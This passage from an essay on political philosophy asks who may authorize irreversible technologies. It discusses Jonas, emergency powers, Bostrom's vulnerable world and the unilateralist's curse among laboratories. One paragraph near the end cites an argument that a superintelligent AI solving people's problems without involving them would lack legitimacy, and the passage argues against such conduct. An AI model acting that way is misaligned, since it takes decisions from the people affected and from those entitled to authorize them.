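Jonas also considered deception, in passages collected in Dinneen's *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (2014). He wrote that mass deception, on the model of Plato's "noble lie", might eventually be all that politics had to offer. A government might have to present policies based on fear as policies based on hope, and it should make society look equal where it could not make it equal. Yet he wrote that perhaps "the grim truth can also inspire", and called this the better hope.

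Many readers have taken these passages at face value. Jokubaitis (2021), in *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization*, concludes that Jonas's ethics is incompatible with liberal democracy. The historian Richard Wolin accused Jonas of flirting with "educational dictatorship". Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, says more mildly that Jonas preferred a benevolent technocracy as a lesser evil. But Chernilo asks how such a government would decide which sacrifices people alive today must make. Some people today are too poor to live decently without using resources that later generations may need.

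Dinneen defends Jonas by reading the remarks on tyranny as examples of the heuristics of fear. On this reading, Jonas describes a future tyranny, as Huxley described a dystopia, so that people will change course while they are still free to. The reading fits the book's conditional language, but it is hard to accept as a complete explanation given Jonas's *Memoirs*, where he says that survival will require limits on freedom and that democracy is not the most suitable form of government for the challenges ahead. Jonas could be warning against tyranny and still be willing to accept it if the warning fails, just as a judge who warns a witness that lying means prison hopes never to pass the sentence but would pass it.

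The proposal to deceive people is harder to defend than the proposal to compel them. Lying can make a government seem legitimate without giving it the right to decide. It also prevents anyone from finding out whether the tyranny has the "right insights" that are supposed to justify it.

### Can anyone have a duty to fear?

Jonas also gave citizens duties to imagine distant harm and then let themselves feel afraid of it. Since people cannot feel an emotion on command, Ferguson asks whether a duty to feel fear makes sense. Saying that someone "ought" to be afraid usually means that fear would fit the danger, be useful or show good character. Ferguson thinks Jonas also meant that people have a duty to use their imagination in ways that tend to produce fear. For example, a driver who once nearly crashed at a junction can choose to recall the incident when approaching it again, even if the driver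 cannot choose to feel afraid.

Aristotle advised lawgivers to make distant dangers seem close so that citizens would stay alert. In Ferguson's reading, Jonas asks citizens to do this for themselves. This is the most democratic part of Jonas's argument, since citizens who did it could vote for restraint and would not need a tyrant to impose it.

Ferguson also raises objections that Jonas leaves largely unanswered. Reasoned argument may motivate people without frightening them. Jonas does not say whether children and people with little power must be as afraid as everyone else. Fear may also lead to paralysis or denial, though the evidence is mixed. Coronel Tarancón cites one study in which good news about emissions weakened people's motivation to reduce them, and another in which dire messages reduced people's belief in global warming.

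### When every option threatens disaster

Jonas's rule works best when one option is dangerous and the other is safe. Suppose instead that a crop disease has a 5% chance of causing a famine that ends civilization. Scientists can release a self-spreading organism that would stop the disease but has a 1% chance of causing an equally bad famine. The rule forbids the release, and if inaction counts as a choice, it also forbids doing nothing.

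Most people would choose the 1% risk. But that means comparing probabilities, which Jonas's rule was meant to make unnecessary. The comparison also depends on how accurate the estimates are. If experts put the risk from the organism anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, believing the worst forecast on each side means doing nothing, because 10% is more than 5%. A more alarming study of the disease could reverse that answer, so under the rule, whoever produces the most frightening forecast determines the decision.

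Coronel Tarancón proposes counting only dangers that the international scientific community recognizes. He compares the public to a patient whose doctor says that only amputating a gangrenous foot will save the leg. The patient loses the foot for nothing by believing a mistaken doctor, but risks losing the leg or dying by disbelieving a correct one. If losing the leg is five times as bad as losing the foot, amputation is better whenever the doctor is more than 20% likely to be right. This rule suits climate change, which scientists have studied for decades, but is less useful for a new technology on which specialists disagree.

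He also applies the comparison to political power. A government strong enough to prevent ecological disaster might abuse its strength, but he argues that disaster is only probable with such a government and guaranteed without one. He wants this authority to be democratic and mentions citizens' assemblies as one possible check on it. His argument depends largely on disaster being guaranteed without the stronger government. If the chance of disaster were 60% without it and 50% with it, the stronger government would reduce the risk by ten percentage points, and a reasonable person might think the risk of abuse is larger than that.

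Jonas's remedy, tyranny, fails his own test. His rule protects the essence of humanity as well as its survival, and a permanent tyranny would threaten that essence. Jokubaitis similarly argues that total technocratic government could dehumanize the people it was meant to protect. Anyone who gives priority to bad forecasts about technology also has to give priority to bad forecasts about tyranny.

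### Safety as a condition of legitimacy

In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Mittiga (2022) makes a more recent argument that does not depend on Jonas's philosophy of nature. It starts from the idea that governments must keep people safe, which Mittiga calls foundational legitimacy. Democracy and individual rights belong to contingent legitimacy. Governments can normally provide both, but in an emergency they may have to choose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people accepted severe limits on movement and assembly as legitimate. Mittiga argues that since climate change is an even graver threat to safety, legitimacy may require a similarly authoritarian approach. Mittiga presents this as a reason to act early, so that governments never face this choice.

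The commentary *Democracy and Climate Action* interprets the article as claiming that authoritarian climate policy would be legitimate if certain premises were true, rather than making the stronger claim that it is legitimate. One of those premises must be that authoritarian measures would work where democratic ones would not, which no theory of legitimacy can establish.

The first premise is also questionable. Safety may be necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy, since a kidnapper who keeps a hostage safe still has no right to hold them. A government that fails to protect its citizens may lose its right to rule, but that right does not pass to whoever promises to protect them better.

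In 2025 the *Journal of Democracy* published several responses to an essay by Lazar and Wallace, who reject authoritarian climate policy. They hold that emergency powers are justified only when they are strictly necessary and the situation is urgent, dangerous, sudden and temporary. Mittiga, in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, answers that hardly anyone disputes the strict necessity requirement, and that climate change is a real emergency. Mittiga now recommends activism and climate assemblies, and says the solution may have to be both more democratic and more authoritarian than present Western government. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace deny that they were attacking a position nobody holds. ZNetwork's *Eco Authoritarianism or Real Upgraded Democracy*, by contrast with Mittiga, argues that Western states have failed on climate because they are not democratic enough.

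The disagreement over whether emergency powers are necessary is partly about what to compare them with. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening if the government does nothing, 4% if parliament passes ordinary laws and 3% if a leader rules by decree. Rule by decree lowers the risk by only one point compared with ordinary laws, though its supporters may cite the seven-point reduction compared with doing nothing. If losing democracy permanently would be as bad as the disaster, rule by decree is worse than ordinary laws if it has more than about a 1% chance of causing that loss.

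### How democracies and autocracies have handled danger

Researchers know too little to say whether authoritarian governments handle climate change better than democracies. Mittiga contends that current evidence does not show democracies doing better. In *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that the type of government is not the main constraint, since supporters of fossil fuels can capture both democracies and autocracies. *Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* finds that autocracies' climate efforts vary with the combination of fossil-fuel wealth and limits on the ruler's power. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change* (2024) describes a notable gap in research on autocracies, even though they produce a growing share of emissions.

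Climate policy is also an imperfect guide to irreversible technology because it consists of thousands of decisions over decades, many of which later governments can correct. For a single dangerous technology, what officials conceal may matter more than how fast they act. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Democracies keep such secrets too, as when the United States built and tested the first atomic bomb without telling its public or most of its Congress.

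The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no functioning democracy had ever suffered a famine, because a free press reports hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it. This is good evidence that democracies respond to visible victims who can vote or whose neighbours can, but it does not address Jonas's worry about victims who are not yet born. Autocrats are not accountable to the unborn either, though, and nobody has shown that they care more about them than elected governments do.

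In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), a study of 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Lührmann and Rooney found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This may be partly because leaders who already want more power look for emergencies to declare.

### Supreme emergency and planning ahead

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a danger could justify breaking even the most basic moral rules only in a "supreme emergency", when it is both close and of an exceptional kind, such as the enslavement or destruction of a people. He thought Britain might have met both conditions when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and bombing cities was its only way to strike back. But Britain had built its bomber fleet by the time the danger of defeat passed, and its leaders kept using it against cities. Most of the German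 civilians who died in the raids died in those later years.

Walzer thought that leaders who kill civilians in an emergency must accept guilt for it, even if they had no better choice. His view separates excuse from authorization, which arguments from danger often confuse. An official who prevents a disaster by acting without permission may have a good excuse, but that excuse does not authorize other officials to do the same.

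In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry argues that emergencies do not rule out deliberation, because people act quickly and well when they have done their thinking beforehand. Someone who has learned resuscitation, for example, does not stop to debate the method. Her other examples include mutual-aid agreements in Canada, Switzerland's fallout shelters and constitutional rules for going to war. In each case, people decide in advance what they will do and who may order it.

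Her argument is particularly effective against Jonas, because the catastrophe he describes is slow enough to leave decades for public debate. It is weaker against dangers that nobody has imagined. The public can approve a plan for a known kind of accident, but permission to do whatever a future emergency requires would set no limits on what could be done.

### The danger that never ends

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a danger that advance planning might not contain. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. For instance, if anyone could make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials, a few people among billions would use it. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some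 point make devastation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at preventing individual crimes and cooperating with one another.

One response he explores is to have everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, which software and human officers would monitor for signs of forbidden activity. He does not recommend building such a system now, and he warns that it could help a tyranny entrench itself.

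A system for catching people who would use a black-ball technology would give officials a lot of power. Suppose 80 of the world's 8 billion people would use one, and the system catches all of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or 10,000 for every real attacker. Missing a single attacker might be catastrophic, so officials would have a strong incentive to detain people on weak evidence.

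Cremer and Kemp, who study existential risk, warn in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that fear of human extinction can be used to justify dangerous powers, including surveillance. They also object that a small and unrepresentative group of researchers has shaped the field, and call for more democratic ways of judging such risks. Black balls may still be possible, but the warning shows that any estimate of the danger has to include what people might do with the powers meant to prevent it.

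The vulnerable world is not an emergency in Walzer's original sense. Once people know how to make a black-ball technology, they cannot reliably forget it, so the surveillance would have to last as long as the knowledge. A permanent power needs the same kind of authorization as a constitution, and a lack of time cannot excuse going without it.

### Conditions for emergency power

These arguments suggest five conditions for acting without ordinary authorization. The danger must be real and imminent, the measure must be necessary and proportionate to the danger, the power must end on a set date, and those who used it must answer for it afterwards. Unlike an irreversible release, a temporary ban on releasing modified organisms could satisfy all five.

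| Condition | Temporary ban on releases | Irreversible release |
|---|---|---|
| **Real and imminent danger** | Possible to meet | Possible to meet |
| **Necessity** | Ordinary law would be too slow or too weak | No reversible measure would work either, including one that only gains time |
| **Proportion** | Officials can relax the ban if it proves too costly | Officials have only a forecast, and cannot adjust the release afterwards |
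| **Time limit** | The ban lapses on a fixed date | The permission can lapse, but the effects continue |
| **Later accountability** | Parliament can end the ban and compensate people | Parliament can punish officials but cannot restore what people lost |

An irreversible act cannot meet the condition of a time limit, and it can only partly meet the condition of accountability. The prospect of punishment may make officials more careful, but that prospect disappears if the act destroys the society that would hold them to account.

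The Roman Republic's dictatorship shows why the time limit matters. A consul, usually at the Senate's request, named a dictator for a particular crisis and for no more than six months. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, defeated the enemy and went back to his farm after about two weeks. The arrangement depended on the old order returning when the dictator left. It failed when Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC and rewrote the constitution, and when Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. A time limit on the office would not limit the effects of releasing a gene drive, because the organism would keep spreading after the dictator resigned.

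### Power to stop and power to act

An emergency power to stop an action is therefore much easier to justify than an emergency power to take one. A safety agency might suspend all releases for 90 days on evidence of danger, with the ban ending after that unless parliament renewed it. This would let experts act on their concerns while leaving the final decision to parliament. It also allows for mistakes by officials, who may misjudge a danger as easily as any well-meaning person able to act alone.

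Stopping a technology can also do harm. In the invented case of the eleven countries, where each year without the release means 10,000 more deaths, a needless 90-day ban would lead to about 2,500 deaths. A government could also keep renewing a ban until it became permanent, as Bostrom fears would happen with a pause on AI. South Africa's constitution limits this danger for states of emergency. A declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, each extension lasts at most three months, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of its members. A similar rule for technology bans would make it harder to turn a temporary ban into a permanent one without public support.

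A power to take an irreversible step without a vote makes sense only if the danger would arrive before a vote could be held. Parliaments can act within days, as Britain's did when it passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 six days after the government introduced it. The Act put a two-year limit on most of its powers, but ministers imposed most lockdown rules separately under an older law, often before Parliament had voted on them. If a danger is equally likely to strike on any day and has an even chance of striking within a month, the chance that it strikes during a six-day wait is about 13%. If it has an even chance of striking within ten years, that chance is about 0.1%.

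Most of the dangers that Jonas, Mittiga and Bostrom describe develop over years, so waiting a week for a vote would add almost nothing to the risk. For faster dangers that people can foresee, a parliament could follow Scarry's advice and settle in advance what evidence would permit a release and who would judge it. That leaves unforeseen dangers that would strike within days, when officials would also have the least time to check whether the release was safe.

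## When many can act alone, who should hold back?

With some technologies, several laboratories, companies or states can each take the same irreversible step without the others' permission. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that these actors will take such steps too often, even if all of them want only the common good. The paper calls this tendency the unilateralist's curse.

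### The most optimistic agent decides

Suppose that five laboratories can each release a modified organism that would in fact do more harm than good. Each laboratory studies the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would be beneficial. Any one laboratory will probably get it right, but the release goes ahead unless all five do, and the chance of that is only 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance of a harmful release is therefore 41%. With twenty laboratories it is 88%. In general, if each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of wrongly favouring an action, the chance that at least one of them acts is

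1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If three of the five laboratories had to agree, the chance of a harmful release would be under 1%.

Nobody in this example is selfish, careless or biased. Bostrom and colleagues treat each agent's estimate as the true value of the action plus a random error, and the errors average out to zero. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the true value in a larger group. If the errors follow a bell curve, the most optimistic of five agents overestimates the value by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and the most optimistic of twenty by 1.87. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. By contrast, the middle opinion in a large group can be very reliable, as Condorcet's jury theorem describes.

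Requiring an actor to find one partner reduces the risk less than one might expect. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign on behalf of AI systems that might deserve moral concern, considers a case in which any two agents can act together. If agreement between two of the twenty laboratories were enough for a release, the chance of a harmful release would still be 61%.

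These figures assume that the laboratories make mistakes independently. In practice, they may all rely on the same flawed study or the same software. Suppose each still has a 10% chance of error, but half of this risk comes from a source that misleads them all at once.

| Chance of a harmful release | Independent errors | Half of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One of five is enough** | 41% | 28% | 10% |
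| **One of twenty is enough** | 88% | 68% | 10% |
| **Three of five must agree** | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |

Shared errors make lone action less dangerous, because there are fewer separate chances of a mistake when laboratories go wrong together. Shared errors also remove most of the protection of a vote. With half of the risk shared, a majority of the five laboratories is about six times as likely to approve a harmful release as it would be with independent errors. Adding voters who have read the same study does little to restore that protection, so a group that wants a reliable vote should look for people with different sources of evidence.

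### Why irreversibility makes the curse worse

If one laboratory wrongly starts something reversible, the other four can stop it. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse still causes problems in such cases. The others may notice the harm late, spend money undoing it, or have to repeatedly stop a laboratory that keeps starting again. But the majority can at least correct the mistake, which it can't do after an irreversible release.

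Irreversibility also makes risk build up over time, just as repeated votes favour an option that becomes permanent after one win. If each of the five laboratories made a fresh judgment every year, with a 10% chance of error each time, a harmful release within ten years would be over 99% likely. The real figure would be lower, because a laboratory that judged correctly last year usually still has the same evidence. However, the cumulative risk can only grow while the laboratories can still act.

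Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, regardless of how many other landowners had decided against importing rabbits.

Even the person who acts may later regret it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he told colleagues, because he feared that Germany was building a bomb. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, but by then he could no longer control how the knowledge was used.

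### What the principle of conformity asks of a dissenter

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for situations where several people acting for the common good could each take or block a step alone. Under it, each person should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to follow the principle, which differ greatly in what they require of someone who still believes the others are wrong.

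One way is for the agents to deliberate together. The dissenter has to share her evidence, listen to the others and be open to persuasion. This may be enough if they disagree because only some of them know certain facts. But the agents may not know who else can act, and discussion can itself be dangerous if the question is whether to reveal a hazardous discovery. People also often still disagree after a full discussion, and deliberation alone does not settle what the dissenter should do then.

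Each agent can also adjust her own judgment without talking to the others. She reasons that her choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others must have concluded that the action is harmful. Suppose that good and harmful releases are equally common. A laboratory that is 90% confident on its own evidence that a release is good should cut its confidence to about 1 in 730 once it takes four contrary judgments into account. That is a lot to ask of people who have heard no argument against their view. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage such calculations.

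*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* defends this approach but notes a complication. If every laboratory reasoned this way, none would act whatever its study had found, so the others' inaction would no longer be evidence of what their studies showed. Each laboratory could then trust its own study again, and the reasoning would start over. The stable solution is for a laboratory that favours the release to go ahead with some probability, which is about one half for the five laboratories.

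The remaining way is to defer to a group procedure. The dissenter may keep her opinion and argue for it in public, but she does not act on it. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any procedure removes the bias towards action, even a rule that the tallest person decides. More plausibly, agents could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote among themselves or, if they cannot communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. American microbiologists created their own procedure in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The suspension lasted until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

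| How the five laboratories decide | A harmful release goes ahead | A good release never happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Each acts on its own judgment** | 41% | 0.001% |
| **Each one in favour acts about half the time** | 23% | 5% |
| **One laboratory decides for all** | 10% | 10% |
| **Majority vote** | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Deference by majority vote gives by far the best results here, and it seems to interfere less with the dissenter's mind than demanding that she stop believing her own evidence. It also gives her a reason to comply other than fear of punishment, since she wants good releases and no harmful ones, and the vote achieves this more often than she would alone. This reason is weaker if she knows something the others don't, or if they all share a mistake she has avoided, and she should then try to show them before they vote. Deferring to existing law is weak where no international law applies,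 because each state then decides for its own laboratories, and the decision to release falls to the most optimistic state instead of the most optimistic laboratory.

### How people behave when one is enough

Few people seem to make these adjustments unprompted. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Participants often acted when the action looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from taking steps that looked good. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. The dislike of sole responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

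In one of the experiments, a group tried to find which of two boxes held a prize. Each player received a private clue of known reliability, and any single player could force the group to open the second box. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava used the experiment's data to simulate this game. Simulated players in a group of three act on average when they are about 76% sure, close to the best threshold for that size. In a group of 50, they still act at about 77%, though they should wait until they are about 97% sure. People appear to miss that they need more certainty when more people could act, though they may not be reckless in general.

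A game with a small cash prize is weak evidence of what a government would do with a dangerous technology. Still, the results somewhat support limiting how many people can take an irreversible step, because the limit works even when those people have never heard of the curse.

### The record of people who acted alone

Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but questions how often it matters. He points out that many institutions already make use of individual error. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later trials are meant to find them. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Most fail, but society gains from the few who succeed. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, badly regulated fields and new technologies.

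Irreversible technologies often fall under all three headings. The malaria example also depends on someone being able to stop the drug later. A laboratory that releases a self-spreading organism takes the last step, so it cannot rely on a later trial to reveal its mistake.

A broader objection is that people who acted alone have mostly done good. Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands, Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Hornbein argues that loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of improving anything already discourage such people, and that a principle of conformity would discourage them further. On this view, anyone who wants to stop an action should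 point to the specific harm it would do.

Readers of the essay replied that the curse assumes shared aims. Slaveholders opposed Tubman because their aims differed from hers, so their opposition was no evidence that she had made a mistake. Few of the examples resemble the release of a new technology. Any hospital that adopted handwashing could have abandoned it, and Petrov helped prevent an irreversible act.

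Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have done more good than harm. One of their difficult cases is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against publication. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also called it embarrassing that the principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

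They offer several replies. People may remember successful lone actors better than unsuccessful ones. Past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them towards the right amount of independence, in which case removing the curse would help only where that deference has faded. The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky, since the separate gambles on new knowledge may have amounted to one large bet that happened to turn out well.

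The historical record is good evidence about common, modest risks but poor evidence about rare, enormous ones. Suppose 99 in 100 lone initiatives each do one unit of good and the other does 1,000 units of harm. Lone initiatives are then very harmful on average, yet a historian who examined 50 of them would have about a 60% chance of finding no disaster. Hornbein's argument is therefore a good defence of dissent, publication and reversible experiments, but a much weaker defence of a self-spreading release. A society can protect those other activities without permitting such releases.

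### When anyone can block

The curse also works in reverse. If five laboratories must all agree to a good release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. National interest explains many vetoes, but some may come from honest misjudgments of the common good. In *Symmetric Tragedies*, the economists Buchanan and Yoon (2000) showed that a similar problem arises among people who pursue their own interests. When many owners can each exclude others from a resource, people use it too little.

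A lone veto can also prevent a catastrophe. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships harassed the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual account, the captain could fire it only if all three senior officers consented, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) notes that the details are disputed. The National Security Archive, a research organization, has published Arkhipov's recollections and reads them as implicit confirmation that the captain could have used the torpedo.

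Whether one objector should be able to stop an action depends on how much worse a mistaken action is than a mistaken refusal. Suppose again that good and harmful releases are equally common. If four laboratories favour a release and one opposes it, one favourable judgment cancels the objection, and the other three put the odds that the release is good at 729 to 1. The single objector should then prevail only if the possible harm is more than 729 times the benefit. If the vote is three to two, the odds are 9 to 1, so the two objectors should prevail whenever the harm could exceed nine times the benefit.

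Even the higher ratio may be realistic for a harm that could be both permanent and worldwide, especially if a blocked project can be proposed again later. But shared errors limit how much reassurance any vote can give. If half of each laboratory's risk of error is shared, a release that all five have approved still has about a 6% chance of being harmful, because the same mistake can lead all of them to approve it.

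### Agreement among the able

Laboratories that avoid the unilateralist's curse by voting among themselves have dealt with one source of error, but they have not shown that they are entitled to decide. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem with a case in which two of the three agents able to take an action favour it, while almost all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it. They suggest that a vote among everyone affected might be morally better, but leave the question open, partly because the agents who can act are much easier to identify than the people affected.

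A vote among those able to act may also be biased. Imagine that twenty laboratories consider developing a self-spreading organism, and fourteen decide it is too dangerous and stop work. The other six develop it and vote unanimously to release it, although most of the laboratories that studied the question were against it. The 2013 version adds that helping capable agents coordinate may simply make powerful groups more powerful. It gives the example of a criminal cartel, which society would prefer to see fall apart.

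*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that try to solve other people's problems without involving them. Even if such a system predicted the results correctly, its solution might be inadmissible because it lacked legitimacy. Similarly, the five laboratories' vote may be excellent evidence that a release would do good, but neither the people living where the organism would spread nor any body entitled to act for them has authorized the release.

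Agents who can act alone may rely on an agreement among themselves to hold back, but they need authorization from others to proceed. Agreeing to hold back is easier to justify for the same reason that an emergency power to stop is easier to justify than a power to act. The microbiologists of 1974, for example, needed nobody's permission to suspend their own experiments.

Democratic authorization is hardest to arrange when the decision is whether to publish a dangerous secret. If a few virologists learn how to make HIV spread through the air, they cannot ask the public whether to publish the method without revealing that it exists. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the experts imagine how informed outsiders would vote, but this leaves the decision with the experts. An elected committee sworn to secrecy could decide instead, though voters would have to trust it without knowing what it had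 been asked.

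## How have societies assessed and authorized risky technologies?

Most new technologies are not secret, so people can debate them publicly before anyone uses them. But early on, nobody can predict how a technology will affect society, and by the time the effects are clear, people often depend on it too much to change it easily. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control. In 1900, for example, a city could have restricted cars easily, but its officials could not have foreseen that suburbs would grow up around cars. A century later the effects were obvious, and many people could not get to work without a car.

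*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that the dilemma rests on assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. The assumption about power is that someone could steer the technology early on if they knew where it was heading. But if several companies or states are developing it separately, there may never be anyone able to steer it.

Collingridge preferred decisions that people can correct cheaply when they turn out badly, and he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A country that orders ten small power stations one after another, instead of one large one, can learn from the first after spending a tenth of the money. This advice is little help with a technology that nobody can correct, except as a reason to delay it or choose another.

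### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is the organized study of a technology's likely effects, meant to inform public decisions before the technology comes into wide use. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose in 1972. The office usually described several possible policies in its reports and left the choice to Congress. It published about 750 studies before Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

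The Danish Board of Technology, a public body, gave laypeople part of the work of assessing technologies through consensus conferences, which began in 1987. About 14 people with no special knowledge of a technology spent two weekends learning about it and choosing questions. They then questioned experts in public for several days and wrote a joint statement. The experts could correct factual errors in the statement but could not change its conclusions.

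| Stage | US Office of Technology Assessment | Danish consensus conference | Who must act on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing a topic** | A committee's request, approved by six senators and six representatives | A subject chosen by the Board of Technology | The staff, who carry out the study |
| **Gathering evidence** | Research papers and comments from an advisory panel | The laypeople's questions and the experts' answers | The authors of the report or statement |
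| **Drawing conclusions** | A report on the policy options | A statement with recommendations | Nobody |
| **Political response** | Perhaps a hearing or a bill | Perhaps a debate in parliament | Nobody, unless parliament passes a law |

Non-binding advice can still have an effect. After the first Danish conference, on gene technology, parliament excluded the genetic engineering of animals from a national research programme. But such influence depends on politicians' goodwill, as did the institutions' survival. In 2012 the Danish board lost its public status and became a private foundation.

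Jasanoff (2003) adds in *Technologies of Humility* that consensus conferences may be held too rarely to have lasting influence, and that the public often gets involved too late to propose alternatives. She contrasts official procedures with a 1998 campaign against a technique for making crop seeds sterile, which would have stopped farmers from replanting seed from their own harvest. When rumours spread that the seed company Monsanto would acquire the technique, an activist group named it the "Terminator" and organized worldwide opposition. Monsanto backed down while the product was still years from the market. The campaigners acted early enough to avoid Collingridge's dilemma, but farmers had not elected them, and some farmers might have wanted the seeds.

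### Four questions for the unknown

Jasanoff mainly criticizes the methods governments use to predict and manage risk, which she calls "technologies of hubris". She argues that analysts who use them concentrate on known dangers, hide value judgments behind technical language and rarely question their starting assumptions. For instance, toxicologists have refined their tests of individual chemicals, although people are exposed to many at once.

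She proposes supplementing these methods with "technologies of humility", habits of inquiry that start from the limits of prediction. They centre on framing (what the project is for), vulnerability (who may be hurt), distribution (who benefits) and learning (how anyone can know). She wants citizens to help answer all four questions early in the research.

In heritable genome editing, scientists would alter the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos and then start a pregnancy, so the child's descendants could inherit the change. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), scientists still cannot rule out unintended changes to other genes. They also cannot confirm that an edit has reached every relevant cell, because examining all the cells would destroy the embryo.

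| | An ordinary risk assessor | An inquiry based on Jasanoff's questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Framing** | Takes editing as the proposed treatment and estimates how often it would fail | Considers whether couples need it when they can already have embryos tested |
| **Vulnerability** | Estimates the harm to the child from faulty or incomplete edits | Also asks people who live with genetic conditions how it would affect them |
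| **Distribution** | Compares total benefits with total harms | Finds out who could afford it and who would profit |
| **Learning** | Tests a sample of cells and reports the remaining uncertainty | Also plans who would follow the children's health, and what would count as a reason to stop |

The same risk can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the alternatives it is compared with. Suppose editing an embryo's genes has a 2% chance of doing serious harm. A couple whose children would all inherit a fatal disorder might accept that risk. But if both parents are carriers of cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 75% chance of being free of the disease, and the chance that all of five embryos would have it is about 1 in 1,000. This couple can almost certainly choose an unaffected embryo, so they have no reason to accept the 2% risk. The risk estimate is correct in both cases, but neither couple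 can use it to decide without first knowing their alternatives.

An obvious criticism is that the four questions provide no rule for deciding. An inquiry might find that editing would help a few couples, that only the rich could afford it at first and that many disabled people oppose it. Officials would still not know whether to permit it. By contrast, a regulator that has set a maximum acceptable risk can compare the estimated risk with that limit and decide.

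One reply is that the regulator's rule comes from whoever set the limit, not from the risk assessment. Jasanoff also presents her approach as a complement to prediction, so an inquiry could use both. In a later essay, she says that where science falls short, decisions must rest on prudence and concern for the vulnerable. That gives officials some direction, but concern for the vulnerable could favour either the parents of a sick child or the disabled people who fear that gene editing will devalue their lives. Her final response to critics in Boston Review describes humility as a collective practice more than a personal attitude, but the participants would still need a way to decide when they disagree.

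### Votes before and after construction

In several countries, a public or an elected body has decided such a disagreement by voting.

| Place and date | Question | Result | State of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Austria, 5 November 1978** | Should a law allowing the Zwentendorf nuclear plant to start up take effect? | 49.5% yes, 50.5% no | Complete, but never started |
| **Finland, 2000–2001** | Would a permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel serve the overall good of society? | Local council 20–7 in favour, Parliament 159–3 | No repository built |
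| **Switzerland, 27 November 2005** | Should the constitution keep genetically modified crops and animals out of farming for five years? | 55.7% yes, with a majority in every canton | No commercial crops in the country |
| **Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–1977** | Should the city allow the riskier experiments with recombinant DNA? | A residents' board unanimously said yes, with conditions, and the city council passed a law | A laboratory planned at Harvard |

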